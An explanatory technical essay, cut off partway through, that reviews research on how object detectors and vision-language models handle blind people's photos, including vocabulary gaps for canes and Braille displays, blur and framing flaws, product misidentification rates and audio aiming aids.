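RAM can return more than four times as many of the names as YOLOv7, but its recall is only 27%, compared with 16% for YOLOv7. Either much of what RAM missed was in its vocabulary but badly learned, or the 36 names it lacked were very common in the frames. None of the seven models did well on the most significant groups.

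All seven models date from 2023 or earlier, so the table doesn't show what a phone can do in late 2026. Newer systems could still share these models' two kinds of failure. A model can miss objects it has no name for, or it can too readily report that an object is present when someone supplies the name.

### How a detector can search for any word

Many open-vocabulary detectors build on a method that OpenAI introduced in 2021 with CLIP, a model trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the web.

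CLIP consists of two neural networks. One turns text into a list of several hundred numbers, and the other turns a picture into a list of the same length. Training adjusts both networks so that a picture's list is similar to the list for its own caption and different from the lists for other captions. Afterwards, anyone can compare a new picture with any words by calculating how similar their lists are. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which multiplies the lists number by number, adds up the products and divides the total by the magnitudes of both lists.

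Suppose each list has only two numbers, and the image of a barrier becomes (0.6, 0.8), the word "barrier" becomes (0.8, 0.6) and the word "bench" becomes (1, 0). All three have length 1, so no division is needed. The similarity with "barrier" is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, and with "bench" it is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.60, so the detector labels the object "barrier".

Google built the detector OWL-ViT by adding layers to CLIP's image and text networks. These layers propose boxes and compare each boxed region with the words being searched for. Google then trained the whole model further on photos with boxes drawn around objects. Grounding DINO learns to match regions with phrases as part of detection, and YOLO-World does something similar, fast enough for live video.

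This design lets a detector accept any word, but the word's list of numbers may not match the object well. If few training captions mention white canes, training may not move the numbers for "white cane" close to those for pictures of white canes, and a picture of one may end up closer to "walking stick".

The choice of word affects the confidence score of each box as well as the benchmark score. *LexiDet-OVD* shows OWL-ViT drawing the same box around the same person beside a food truck, with a score of 0.199 for "person" and 0.087 for "human". If an app discarded boxes scoring below 0.10, someone who asked for a human would hear nothing. Averaged over 30 classes, Grounding DINO's scores for the best and worst wordings with the same meaning were 23 points apart on COCO photos and 30 points apart on photos from LVIS, a benchmark with rarer objects. For OWLv2, a later version of OWL-ViT, the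 gap was only about five points on both, so developers can greatly reduce this problem by choosing a detector that is less sensitive to wording.

Product names are harder. *Fine-Grained Open-Vocabulary Object Detection with Fined-Grained Prompts*, a 2025 paper on telling similar products apart, gives the example of a packet of dried fruit sold as "Liuliumei Green". The detectors' text networks had no entry for the name. When the packet was described by its colour, shape and small print instead, the detectors drew false boxes that matched only single words of the description. A person with a tin of pears and a tin of peaches that feel the same would have both problems, because the detector may not recognise the brand name and "tin with a picture of fruit" describes both tins.

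### Canes, Braille displays and the captions of the web

In *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users*, Massiceti, Longden and colleagues (2023) tested 25 versions of CLIP on two collections of photos taken by blind people and two from the web, including COCO. For each photo, the model had to pick the right name from a short list. Accuracy was 15 percentage points lower on average for the blind people's photos. The largest version had the smallest gap, 6.7 points, and a small version trained on less data had the largest, 22.8.

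Those 15 points combine the effects of photo quality and of the objects photographed. To measure the effect of the objects alone, the team used ORBIT, a collection of videos that 67 blind and low-vision people took of 486 of their own belongings. The researchers classed 55 of these as disability objects, which help blind people in some way, such as dog leads and hearing aids. Only blind people use 42 of the 55, such as guide canes, Braille displays and devices that beep when a cup is nearly full. The other 431 belongings are everyday things such as keys, wallets and remote controls. Blind or low-vision people filmed all 486, so a general difference between blind and sighted photographers can't explain a gap between the two groups of objects.

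For every test, CLIP chose between 20 names, so guessing would be right 5% of the time.

| Objects | Alone in the picture | In a cluttered scene |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 58.9% | 50.9% |
| All disability objects | 41.8% | 25.8% |
| Only those that blind people alone use | 36.5% | 22.6% |

When objects are filmed alone, the gap in the paper's table is 17.1 points for all disability objects and 22.4 for those that only blind people use. In clutter it grows to 25.1 and 28.3, an increase of six to eight points. The paper's text gives 21.1 and 25.3 for objects filmed alone, but these figures match the table's averages of the two settings. This error makes clutter appear to add only three to four points.

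The objects' names are part of the problem. When the team gave CLIP descriptions written by the language model GPT-4 as well as the names, the better of two methods cut the gap from 17.1 points to 6.9 for objects filmed alone, and from 25.1 to 15.2 in clutter. So descriptions help a model choose between 20 candidates, although they caused false boxes when a detector had to search a whole photo for a product. CLIP was also 7.1 points more accurate when the researchers described objects by colour ("yellow mug") than by material ("plastic cup"), but blind people often describe their things by how those things feel to the touch.

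The team traced these weaknesses to the captions in three large web image collections used to train such models. Names of disability objects appeared 16 to 17 times less often than names of everyday objects.

That ratio compares mentions per name, so it depends on how many names the researchers searched for. They used 5 to 16 names for each group of similar disability objects but only two for each group of everyday objects, and rare synonyms pull the average down. In LAION-2B, the largest collection, the 222 names for disability objects had 70,939 mentions. At 5 to 16 names per group, that makes 14 to 44 groups with about 1,600 to 5,100 mentions each. The 312 everyday names make 156 groups with about 9,900 mentions each. Everyday objects therefore have about two to six times as many mentions per group, a smaller gap than the headline ratio.

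The gap between everyday and disability objects also appears in detection. Massiceti and colleagues ran OWL-ViT on 180 photos of 20 objects, the ones CLIP had recognised best and worst. OWL-ViT found six of the ten everyday objects in all nine photos of each, but only three of the ten disability objects. Its correct boxes had an average score of 0.084 for everyday objects and 0.016 for disability objects, while its wrong boxes averaged 0.008 for both. A threshold of 0.03 would remove most wrong boxes and keep most correct ones for everyday objects, but it would probably also remove most correct boxes for disability objects such as canes and Braille displays. The test is small, but it suggests that using one threshold for all objects will favour the common ones.

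### Whether any-word search and more data solve the problem

One could argue that all this is temporary, because fixed lists caused the original problem and detectors that accept any word have removed them. The web has pictures of nearly everything, and training collections keep growing. If these trends continue, every object with a name will eventually be in every detector's vocabulary, and it will no longer matter which classes a benchmark includes.

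Even the early BLIP caught most of the 90 objects, and the largest CLIP models had the smallest gap on blind people's photos. But in the tests by Massiceti and colleagues, more web data raised accuracy on everyday and disability objects alike, and the gap between the two stayed roughly constant. This may be because a bigger sample of the same web contains about the same proportions of each. LAION-2B has almost six times as many captions as LAION-400M, with 3.9 times as many mentions of disability objects and 3.6 times as many of everyday objects.

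These CLIP models date from 2021 to 2023, and newer ones might not follow the same pattern. *NavAble* (Hwang, Monon and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on objects that blind travellers look for, such as handrails, lift buttons and the push buttons of audible crossing signals. It used photographs taken with a chest-mounted camera on and around a university campus in Massachusetts. The study scored each model on how well the area it marked overlapped the object's true outline, which is the measure benchmarks use for boxes, applied to exact shapes. Without extra training, the best of five open-vocabulary models averaged 26% across ten kinds of object. SAM 3, Meta's 2025 model, did worse, averaging 19%.

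Results again varied widely by object. The best model reached 68% for lifts and 64% for bus stops, which are large and common in web pictures. None of the five models got above 3% for crossing buttons, although all of them accepted the name as a prompt.

Large vision-language models did better. On 363 test images, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored an average precision of 31.5 for its boxes, against 12.2 for the best open-vocabulary model on the full test set, though the two figures are not strictly comparable. When Hwang's team prompted it to point at the object instead, 69% of its points landed on the object. A point is often enough for someone reaching for a lift button. Hwang and colleagues treat these models only as a reference because a pedestrian can't depend on a distant server for constant, fast answers, though this objection matters less indoors.

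#### False alarms on request

Searching for a named object allows a kind of error that a fixed list does not, because the program starts from the assumption that the object might be there. BLIP made this error often, giving 163 false yeses per 100 objects present. The main test in *LexiDet-OVD*, like the fifty-photo test of *VisionAssist*, searches for an object only in photos that contain it, so its scores mostly miss such errors.

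Detecting barriers on the pavement without false alarms takes a lot of work. Feng, Hamilton-Fletcher and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Computer-Vision based Construction Site Detection for Assistive-Technology Applications*, used YOLO-World to find construction sites for blind pedestrians in New York. When they searched for "white traffic barricade", the detector could label a car as a barricade if it was the only white thing in view. It also mistook fire hydrants for traffic cones and grass for a green construction wall.

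The team dealt with this in three ways. They searched for about a dozen phrases, including several for the same object, such as "green wall" and "dark green wall", in case one worked better. They also searched for 11 things they did not want, such as "white car", "fire hydrant" and "grass". A hydrant then scores higher as a hydrant than as a cone, and the program discards it. Finally, they set a separate threshold for each group of words, from 0.005 for construction walls to 0.12 for traffic cones.

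YOLO-World kept confusing scaffolding poles with lamp posts and window frames, so the team trained a separate detector on 447 photos of scaffolding. One volunteer then recorded a half-mile walk through Brooklyn, and the complete system checked each video frame for a construction site. It found 77% of the frames that showed one, and 72% of the frames it flagged were correct. Cones and barrels, which are common in YOLO-World's training data, were easy to recognise even from the side at ten metres. Barricades had been added to the vocabulary, but the detector had not learned them as well as cones, and from ten metres the system recognised a site marked by barricades only when the camera faced it almost head-on.

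#### What examples can fix

Developers would do better to collect photos of the missing objects than to wait for more web data. Hwang and colleagues trained SAM 3 further on 3,703 of their own images and tested it in places not shown in those images. The average overlap rose from 19% to 70%.

| Object | SAM 3 as released | After training on 3,703 images |
|---|---|---|
| Bus stop | 60% | 88% |
| Lift | 47% | 70% |
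| Door-opening button | 16% | 61% |
| Handrail | 15% | 59% |
| Pedestrian crossing | 11% | 83% |
| Pedestrian signal | 1% | 60% |
| Push button of an audible signal | under 1% | 46% |

Some of this gain probably comes from learning the annotators' habits, such as whether a lift button includes its housing, which no model could guess from the word. But those habits can't explain all of a rise from almost nothing to 60%. The team also dropped about a fifth of the candidate images because annotators could not agree on them, so the hardest cases are missing from the test.

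Hwang's team also tested another of their models on footage from two mobility robots with cameras about half a metre above the ground. The model averaged 63% on the team's own test images, but only 16% on footage from one robot and 23% on footage from the other. Different scenes as well as different camera heights may have caused the drop, but a model trained on one campus with one camera clearly does not yet recognise the same objects reliably elsewhere.

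Zandi, Azami and colleagues (2026), in *ROD-Dataset*, tried to avoid this by merging 29 public collections and adding their own photos from Tehran and Toronto, where bins and electrical boxes look different. The resulting dataset, ROD, has more than 24,000 images with 25 kinds of street object, including traffic cones, manholes and guard rails. Six YOLO detectors small enough to run on a phone each found more than 86% of the obstacles in ROD's test images. The detector with the best mAP missed more obstacles than at least one of the others, so a developer who chose by mAP would not have got the one with the fewest misses. The team has not tested the detectors in a third city, and 86% is an optimistic guide to how they would do there because the test images come from the same pool of collections as the training images.

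A much easier remedy sometimes works. Massiceti and colleagues gave CLIP five example photos of each of the 20 objects it had to choose between. The program averaged the lists of numbers that CLIP produced from each object's five photos, then matched each new photo to the object with the closest average, without using words.

| Objects | Alone, no examples | Alone, five examples | Cluttered, no examples | Cluttered, five examples |
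|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 58.9% | 88.3% | 50.9% | 69.1% |
| Disability objects | 41.8% | 86.2% | 25.8% | 54.5% |
| Gap in points | 17.1 | 2.1 | 25.1 | 14.6 |

Five example photos almost close the gap for objects filmed alone. In clutter, the model still misidentifies nearly half of the disability objects, and using up to 40 examples did not help. The method narrowed the gap much more for versions of CLIP trained on over a billion web pictures than for those trained on fewer than 100 million.

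ORBIT's objects are individual belongings, so the five photos show the same cane that the model then has to recognise. Teachable recognisers work this way, which suits someone who wants an app to learn their own keys. The approach is less useful for barriers, because nobody can photograph one before a road crew puts it up.

#### Nobody asks for a branch

Any-word search works best when the user knows what to ask for, as with the keys. A pedestrian doesn't ask about an overhanging branch they aren't expecting. The developer has to enter the names of such objects beforehand, so the detector again depends on a fixed list, this time of search terms. Feng's team wrote its list for construction sites. ROD's 25 classes include trees and guard rails but not overhanging branches or barrier posts, which the focus group put at the top of its list of obstructions.

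A developer could avoid listing every object by using a very general prompt. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) tested this with unusual objects that an image generator had added to street photos. Grounding DINO found some of them with the prompt "object on the street" but missed others, even at a low threshold of 0.1, and changing the prompt changed which ones it missed in the same scenes. That prompt also would not describe a branch at head height.

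## Photographs taken without sight

A good benchmark score predicts good performance for a blind user only if the test photos resemble the ones the user takes. COCO's photos came mostly from Flickr, where people post pictures they like, so a sighted person had already approved nearly every photo. Chiu, Zhao and Gurari (2020), in *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems*, point out that the makers of such datasets usually discard any remaining poor photos. A blind person photographing a tin of fruit can't check the picture, so the program gets whatever the camera captured.

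Engineers call it distribution shift when the images a program processes in use differ from those in its training and test sets. A detector that learned "cup" from sharp, upright, whole cups may fail on half a cup lying on its side, and its COCO score won't show this.

### How blind people's photos differ

Most of what researchers know about these photos comes from VizWiz, an app that sent a blind person's photo and spoken question to sighted helpers. Users wanted answers on the spot and typically waited nearly two minutes for them. Researchers later published 39,181 of the photos, about one in six without a question. In *Captioning Images Taken by People Who Are Blind*, Gurari, Zhao and colleagues (2020) paid crowd workers to write five captions for each photo, and found that the subjects also differ from those in COCO. About 63% of the photos contain text, and only 54% of the 3,000 most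 common words in the captions are also among the 3,000 most common in COCO's captions.

Chiu's team asked five workers to mark each photo for six flaws and to say whether they could recognise its contents. The values for blur and framing in the last column are calculated from the team's other figures.

| Flaw | What it means | Share of all photos | Share of photos with this flaw that workers could not recognise |
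|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | Part of a necessary object is outside the picture | 56% | 19% |
| Blur | The camera moved or did not focus | 41% | 26% |
| Rotation | The picture needs turning before a person can view it properly | 18% | 8% |
| Too dark | Too little light | 6% | just over 40% |
| Too bright | Too much light | 5% | just over 40% |
| Obstruction | A finger or another object blocks the view | 4% | just over 40% |

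A photo counts as having a flaw if at least two of the five workers marked that flaw. It also counts as having "no issues" if at least two workers chose that label, as they did for 48% of photos, so the same photo can count as both badly framed and fine. The 56% of photos counted as badly framed therefore include many mild cases.

The share of photos counted as unrecognisable depends on how many of the five workers must agree. It is 14.8% if two are enough, 9% if it takes three, and 2% if it takes all five. A better program is unlikely to help with these photos, so the user needs a better picture.

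Phone cameras have improved since VizWiz users took these photos, especially in poor light, so blur and darkness are probably less common now. Better cameras don't correct poor aim, though, so a user can still photograph the wrong part of a tin.

Motion blur harms small print much more than large shapes. If the user's hand turns the phone at 10 degrees a second while the shutter is open for a thirtieth of a second, and the focal length is 1,500 pixels, every point smears across about 9 pixels (1,500 × 0.175 ÷ 30, where 0.175 is 10 degrees in radians). The barrier, 300 pixels high from five metres away, stays easy to recognise. On a tin 30 centimetres from the camera, a brand name 2 centimetres high covers 100 pixels and stays legible. Lettering 2 millimetres high covers only 10 pixels, and neighbouring letters run together, so the program can read the brand but cannot reliably tell whether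 the tin holds pears or peaches.

Sighted workers could recognise 92% of the rotated photos, a higher rate than for the photos as a whole, presumably because they can tilt their heads. But programs are much less accurate on rotated photos, as the tests below show. Rotation is a good candidate for a software fix because a program can try a photo in all four orientations without asking the user for anything.

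### What happened to the ImageNet models

The first large test of object recognition on photos taken by blind people used image classifiers rather than detectors. The standard benchmark for classifiers was ImageNet, a collection of web photos sorted into 1,000 categories. In *A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People*, Bafghi and Gurari (2023) tested 100 ImageNet models on 8,900 VizWiz photos, each showing at least one of 200 ImageNet categories. An answer counted as correct if it named any labelled object in the photo.

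All 100 models did worse on the blind people's photos, by 16 to 42 percentage points. The best, a network called VOLO, fell from 87.0% on ImageNet to 57.2%. Its accuracy was 56.9% on blurred photos, 55.4% on dark ones, 54.7% on badly framed ones, 53.1% on ones that were too bright and 49.6% on rotated ones. It was lowest, at 40.8%, when something blocked the view, though there were only 169 such photos.

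Most of the loss has little to do with these flaws. VOLO scored 59.7% on the photos that the researchers classed as clean, already 27 points below its ImageNet score, and 51.8% on flawed photos, only eight points lower again. The two groups overlap, however. Of the 7,147 photos with quality labels, 3,949 count as clean and 5,193 as flawed, so at least 1,995 photos, about half of the clean ones, are in both groups. Even so, the subjects of the photos probably account for much of the drop. Bafghi and Gurari found that photos of the same category varied more in the blind people's photos than in ImageNet. Removing all the blur would still leave a model much less accurate in a blind person's home than on ImageNet.

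These classifiers are now outdated, and the apps on blind people's phones run much more capable models. But the test also showed that artificial flaws are a poor substitute for real ones. ImageNet-C is a version of ImageNet with computer-generated blur, glare and other damage. A model that scored ten points higher than another on ImageNet-C typically scored only 5.6 points higher on the flawed VizWiz photos, and only 4.2 points higher for blur alone. Training methods designed to make models robust added almost nothing beyond what a model's ImageNet score predicted. Training on much larger collections of photos added about four points. Massiceti and colleagues found that even CLIP was 15 points less accurate on blind people's photos.

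### What users run into

Garg and colleagues surveyed 86 screen-reader users, 77% of whom used AI to identify products at least once a week. Two thirds of those who answered a question about the hardest part of the process chose taking a good photo. Most (63%) needed two or three photos per item. Getting the information took two to four minutes for 48% and five to nine minutes for another 20%.

Respondents thought bad framing, blur and the wrong distance harmed the answers most. Fifteen were unsure whether rotation mattered, which is understandable, because a user cannot compare the answer with the one an upright photo would have produced.

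The most common complaint about the answers was that they were accurate but left out the detail the person wanted, such as the type of beans or the shade of a lipstick. The dangerous mistakes identified the right sort of product but got a detail wrong. Apps identified frozen shrimp as frozen chicken, garlic powder as turmeric, and agave nectar as maple syrup. One respondent used the wrong variety of a lotion and didn't know it had left a white film on their skin until someone mentioned it. Others got the wrong name for a medicine. One of them noticed only because the prescription was taking too long to finish, and then called the pharmacy.

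### Testing four models on 1,859 products

Garg's team then measured how much photo flaws contribute to such mistakes. They started with 23,431 VizWiz photos and kept those that contained text and that at least three of five crowd workers had been able to caption. From these they selected photos in which at least four of the five workers had seen no flaw, and photos in which at least four had marked the same flaw. After removing photos without a product, four researchers spent more than three months recording the product, brand and variety in each remaining photo, for example "soup, Campbell's, tomato, low sodium". This left 729 clean photos and 1,130 flawed ones.

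The team asked four vision-language models to describe every photo. Two were commercial models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Anyone can download and run the other two, Llama 3.2 90B from Meta and Molmo 72B from the Allen Institute for AI. The researchers read all 7,436 descriptions without knowing which model had written each one. They marked a description as correct only if it had the product, brand and variety right.

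| Photo | Number of photos | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 | Molmo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flaw | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| Any flaw | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Framing only | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
| Blur and framing | 242 | 71.1% | 67.8% | 36.4% | 35.5% |
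| Blur and rotation | 75 | 57.3% | 66.7% | 36.0% | 18.7% |
| Framing and rotation | 146 | 77.4% | 70.5% | 47.3% | 28.1% |
| Blur, framing and rotation | 132 | 63.6% | 65.2% | 27.3% | 15.9% |
| Any two or more flaws | 670 | 69.4% | 66.9% | 36.1% | 27.8% |

The best model, GPT-4.1, gave wrong or incomplete answers for 1.5% of the clean photos, 25% of the flawed ones, and 31% of those with several flaws. A user whose photos were half clean and half flawed would get about one such answer in every seven or eight.

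Rotation alone lowered GPT-4.1's score by nine points and Molmo's by 52, so developers can't assume that what works for one model will work for another. The figures for small groups of photos are rough. The 57.3% for blur and rotation comes from 75 photos, and the true rate could be between 46% and 68%, so the result doesn't show that adding bad framing makes a photo easier to read.

A second flaw does less damage than the first. In Garg's analysis, GPT-4.1's odds of a correct answer (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are about 61 to 1 for a photo with none of the three flaws. Blur multiplies the odds by 0.062, and bad framing by 0.082. If the two effects were independent, a photo with both flaws would have odds of 61 × 0.062 × 0.082 = 0.31, a success rate of 24%. The actual rate was 71%. Garg and colleagues suggest that once a photo is bad enough to confuse a model,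 further flaws matter less. The products may also explain part of the difference, because a packet with a large, famous logo can be recognisable even in a very poor photo.

#### Guessing the missing part

Models can misidentify a product when a photo lacks some of the information they need. Garg's team gave four models a photo of a twelve-pack of Sprite Zero with the brand name out of frame. GPT-4.1 identified it as Dr Pepper Zero, and the other three as Pepsi Zero. Gemini identified a blurred can of kidney beans as sliced strawberries in syrup. These answers would not sound doubtful to someone who couldn't see the products.

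The same guessing sometimes works. Two of the four models correctly identified a bag of Tide Pods from the letters "Tid" and "DS". A small change in the photo can also fix the answer. All four models failed on a blurred, sideways photo of a box of Mucinex, a cough medicine, in which half of the "M" was outside the picture. Three of the four got it right in another photo with the whole "M" visible.

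#### What the 75% leaves out

The 75% figure is too harsh in one respect, because descriptions that gave the right brand but left out the variety counted as wrong. Such incomplete answers are usually much safer than false ones. The team also did not take flawed and unflawed photos of the same products, so differences between the products may explain some of the gap.

The evaluation by Garg's team is too generous in other respects. The team kept only photos that most workers could caption and dropped any product that the researchers themselves could not identify, which removed the photos on which a wrong answer is most likely. This could matter a lot for medicines. Garg's team cites a study by Davis and colleagues in which only 46% of 265 VizWiz photos of medicine packaging were legible.

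The team also dropped any photo with more than one product in it, so the test contains almost no clutter like that found on a kitchen counter. It doesn't include keys or barriers either. It is a good measure of how well a model reads the label on one packet, in a photo that a sighted person can read with some effort.

### Newer models and poor photos

Newer models have since replaced GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and accuracy on blind people's own photos is improving. In a diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, descriptions from Microsoft's older captioning models averaged 1.96 out of 3 for accuracy. In their later study, GPT-4o's descriptions averaged 2.9. The participants in the later study were all experienced users of such apps, so they may take better photos than beginners. GPT-4o was still weak at reading fine detail, and about 35% of its answers to follow-up questions about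 text and graphics contained something false, including one that confused 100 mg and 200 mg doses of a medicine.

*Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026), the most recent evidence on blur, compares models with sighted people on photos of 16 kinds of object. Blur lowered the accuracy of every model, and seven of them, including the three main frontier models, lost as much accuracy as people did. No model tolerated more blur than people did.

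A model that copes with blur as well as people do should identify many more of the products in Garg's test than GPT-4.1 did, because sighted researchers had identified all of them. But the researchers could take their time, zoom in and look products up online. The result also suggests a limit, because a model that copes with blur no better than people do won't help with the 9% of VizWiz photos that most sighted workers gave up on. And *Telling Is Not Seeing* didn't use blind people's photos, so the gap between artificial and real flaws in Bafghi and Gurari's test applies here too.

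Few tests of the newest models use blind people's own pictures. One is *VIABench* (2026), which uses video from blind people. In one clip, the user was on an ordinary staircase but asked a question as if it were an escalator. Models with downloadable weights described a nonexistent fault in the escalator, while commercial models recognized the stairs. A benchmark built from sighted people's questions would be unlikely to include this one. The downloadable models included InternVL-3.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, which also answered a question about a washing machine's remaining time as if the user could see the display.

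Researchers still use the VizWiz photos. *Lost in Contrast* (2026), for example, uses them to test whether a model can tell when a photo doesn't contain the answer. The photos have been public for years, so developers may have trained newer models on them, which could partly account for a high score.

### Sounds that help with aiming

Framing is the most common flaw, so an obvious remedy is to help the user point the camera. *Revisiting Blind Photography in the Context of Teachable Object Recognizers* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes a phone app that does this with sound. Three times a second, the phone sends a frame to a server, where a neural network estimates the centre of the object from the position of the user's hand near it. The app then plays a tone on the left, on the right or in the middle. When the object is in the centre of the frame, the pitch rises and the phone vibrates.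 The app is silent when it finds no object. The tone is the same whether the object is too high or too low, so the user has to find out which by trial and error.

Nine blind women, most of them with little or no experience of photography, each took 525 photos of 15 household products. The product was completely missing from fewer than 2% of the photos taken against a plain background and from 8% of those taken in a cluttered setting. The whole product was in the frame in 60 to 80% of photos.

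These numbers look good, but nobody in the study took photos without the sounds, so it is hard to tell how much the sounds contributed. The closest comparison is an earlier study by Kacorri and colleagues, which used the same 15 kinds of product but gave no guidance. Lee's participants were 16 years older on average and had less experience with phone cameras, yet object recognisers trained on their photos were about as accurate as those in the earlier study, which is weak evidence that the guidance helped.

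The guidance also had an average error rate of 39% against the correct signals, and it was worst for products such as chewy bars, which the program often failed to find. Participants tended to trust the sounds even after a practice session that showed them the errors. Lee and colleagues conclude that the program should use a stricter threshold for playing a sound.

*Generative UI as an Accessibility Bridge* (2026) describes a prototype for blind people who sell things online. It runs an object detector ten times a second and announces where the item is in the frame. In a test with only four participants, items ended up an average of 46 pixels from the centre of the photo, compared with 123 pixels with Seeing AI and 127 with an iPad's ordinary camera. This is a large improvement in aim, but it doesn't show whether a program then recognises the items more often, since a well-centred photo can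 still be blurred.

Both systems have to find the object before they can guide the camera to it. The prototype for sellers uses a detector trained on COCO, so an item outside COCO's 80 classes may get no guidance. Lee's participants had the most trouble with small objects, which suggests that keys would be difficult too. The approach also doesn't help with a barrier that the pedestrian isn't expecting.

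Seeing AI beeps to help users bring a product or its barcode into view. In Garg's survey, 14 people liked the feature and 27 had mixed or negative experiences with it. One called it "a game of hot and cold". Some complained that it made them fit the whole object into the picture when they needed only a small part. Others said they couldn't hold the phone still enough to make the small adjustments it required.

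### Why "not clear" is not enough

An app can also check a photo after the user has taken it. Chiu and colleagues wanted to spare VizWiz users the two-minute wait to learn that their photo was useless. They tested five existing programs that rate image quality, but none could separate photos that people could recognise from those they couldn't. So they trained their own models on the VizWiz photos to detect unrecognisable pictures and identify their flaws.

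When an app rejects a photo without naming the flaw, the user has little idea how to fix it. Be My AI may suggest taking another picture or asking whether the photo is out of focus. Of the 47 people who commented on Be My AI's feedback in Garg's survey, 26 were positive, and the other 21 often said that it didn't explain how to solve the problem. One said it was hard to tell whether the fault was in the lighting, the placement or the angle. Another pointed out that many users have been blind since birth and wrote that "you have to tell someone how to fix it". Respondents rated their confidence in knowing why a photo wasn't good enough at an average of 2.4 out of 5, and only six were very or extremely confident. Several wanted advice while they were aiming the camera.

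Mandal, Ghadiyaram and colleagues (2023), in *Helping Visually Impaired People Take Better Quality Pictures*, built a prototype that gives this kind of advice. It rates the photo from "bad" to "excellent", names up to three problems and how severe they are, and suggests a fix for each. It suggests moving the phone away from the object if the photo is blurred, and turning on the flash or the lights if it is dark. It can also report which part of the picture is affected. They trained its model on about 40,000 VizWiz photos and 2.7 million human judgements of them.

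The prototype gives advice about blur, shake, brightness, darkness and graininess, but not framing or rotation, so it would not help someone whose Sprite box is half out of the picture. Mandal and colleagues report no trial with blind users and describe the advice as an early demonstration. Following such advice also takes effort. Some of Garg's respondents have other disabilities that make it hard to hold a phone steady or turn it precisely, and for them "hold the phone still" is no more useful than "not clear".

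### Video and better training data

Instead of asking for another photo, an app could record a short video and choose the best frame. Mandal's team demonstrated this with one frame per second from videos that blind people had made. If each frame had an independent 25% chance of failing, all three frames of a three-second clip would fail 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 1.6% of the time. In practice the frames share lighting and distance, and often cut off the same half of the tin, so the gain will be much smaller and probably come mostly from avoiding blur. The selection program must also pick the right frame. Mandal's rates technical quality, so it could choose a sharp picture of the counter over a slightly blurred one of the keys.

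Video would help most when a single photo can't show everything the user needs. One respondent in Garg's survey described turning a can repeatedly to piece together its label. A model that combines text from several frames could read the label while the user turns the can once.

The remedy that requires the least effort from users is to train models on photos like theirs. Garg and colleagues suggest taking clean product photos, adding increasing amounts of blur or cropping by computer, and training a model to give the same answer each time. They didn't test this, and the ImageNet-C results suggest that gains on artificial flaws will shrink by about half on real ones. They also suggest having a program fill in the missing part of a badly framed photo in several plausible ways before a model describes it. Some of those versions would presumably show the wrong product, such as Pepsi for the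 Sprite box.

Real photos from blind people should work better, and VizWiz already supplies 39,181. Mandal's quality model, trained on these photos, also outperformed rival models on frames from a separate collection of blind people's videos. But it predicts how good a photo is, and neither Mandal's nor Garg's team measured how much the same training helps a model name products. A developer who trains on VizWiz will also need to test on new photos from blind people, because a model that has learned the VizWiz photos may do no better in a new user's kitchen.

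## Finding one thing in a cluttered room

A detector that scores well at naming objects in still images may still be an unreliable aid at home, where the user's task is often to find something. Someone looking for their keys moves the camera around with dozens of other things in view, and the search ends only when they are holding the keys. Even a sharp, well-lit and properly framed photo won't help if the keys are under a newspaper or in another room.

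### How clutter causes mistakes

The most obvious problem is that clutter covers things. A detector learns what keys look like mostly from pictures that show most of the bunch. If a newspaper covers 60% of a bunch that is 26 pixels wide in the shrunken photo, only a strip of metal about 10 pixels wide is visible, and that could be a teaspoon. The confidence score for "keys" drops, perhaps below the threshold. It also matters which part is covered. If a jar hides the picture on the label, a tin of pears looks much like a tin of peaches, even if most of the tin is visible.

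Clutter also spreads out, so the user has to hold the phone further away to fit everything in, which makes each object smaller in the photo. The keys are about 26 pixels wide in a photo that spans two metres of counter, and about 102 pixels wide in one that spans half a metre. The closer photo is much easier for a detector, but the user then needs four photos to cover the same counter and may leave gaps between them.

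Every extra object is another chance of a false alarm. If a detector mistakes any given object for keys 1% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 2% on a table with two other things on it. On a counter with 30 other things, the same detector has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99³⁰).

A detector may fail to separate objects that touch. If the keys lie on a pile of coins, it may draw one box around the whole pile and label it as something else, or score every label too low to report. If two sets of keys overlap, the step that removes duplicate boxes may delete the box around the user's keys and keep the one around another household member's.

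### "What is this?" and "where is mine?"

When someone asks a program to find their keys, it has to rule out everything else in the room, and sometimes the right answer is that the keys aren't there. Identifying a tin that someone holds up is simpler. The tin is close to the camera and certainly there, so the program only has to name it.

Finding your own keys is harder than finding any keys, because the word "keys" fits every bunch in the house. In *People with Visual Impairment Training Personal Object Recognizers*, Kacorri, Kitani and colleagues (2017) analysed 33,543 questions that VizWiz users had asked about their photos. The users often knew that they had a shirt, a can or a medicine, and wanted to know its colour, flavour or brand. The researchers then asked eight blind people to choose up to 50 things at home that they would like an app to recognise. They chose things like seasoned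 and unseasoned breadcrumbs, or two scents of the same body wash, and one chose only T-shirts.

A detector that finds every bunch of keys in a shared house would do very well on a benchmark, but its user would still have to work out which bunch was theirs.

### Four reasons for "not found"

Suppose the keys are under a newspaper on the kitchen counter. The user photographs the counter, and the app reports that it found no keys. The user can't tell from that answer why the app didn't find them.

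| Why the app found nothing | What the user should do next |
|---|---|
| Absent: the keys are somewhere else | Search another room |
| Hidden: something covers the keys | Lift things up, or feel under them |
| Out of view: the keys are on a part of the counter that the photo left out | Move the phone |
| Unrecognised: the keys are in plain view, but the detector missed them | Try from closer or from another side, or feel across the counter |

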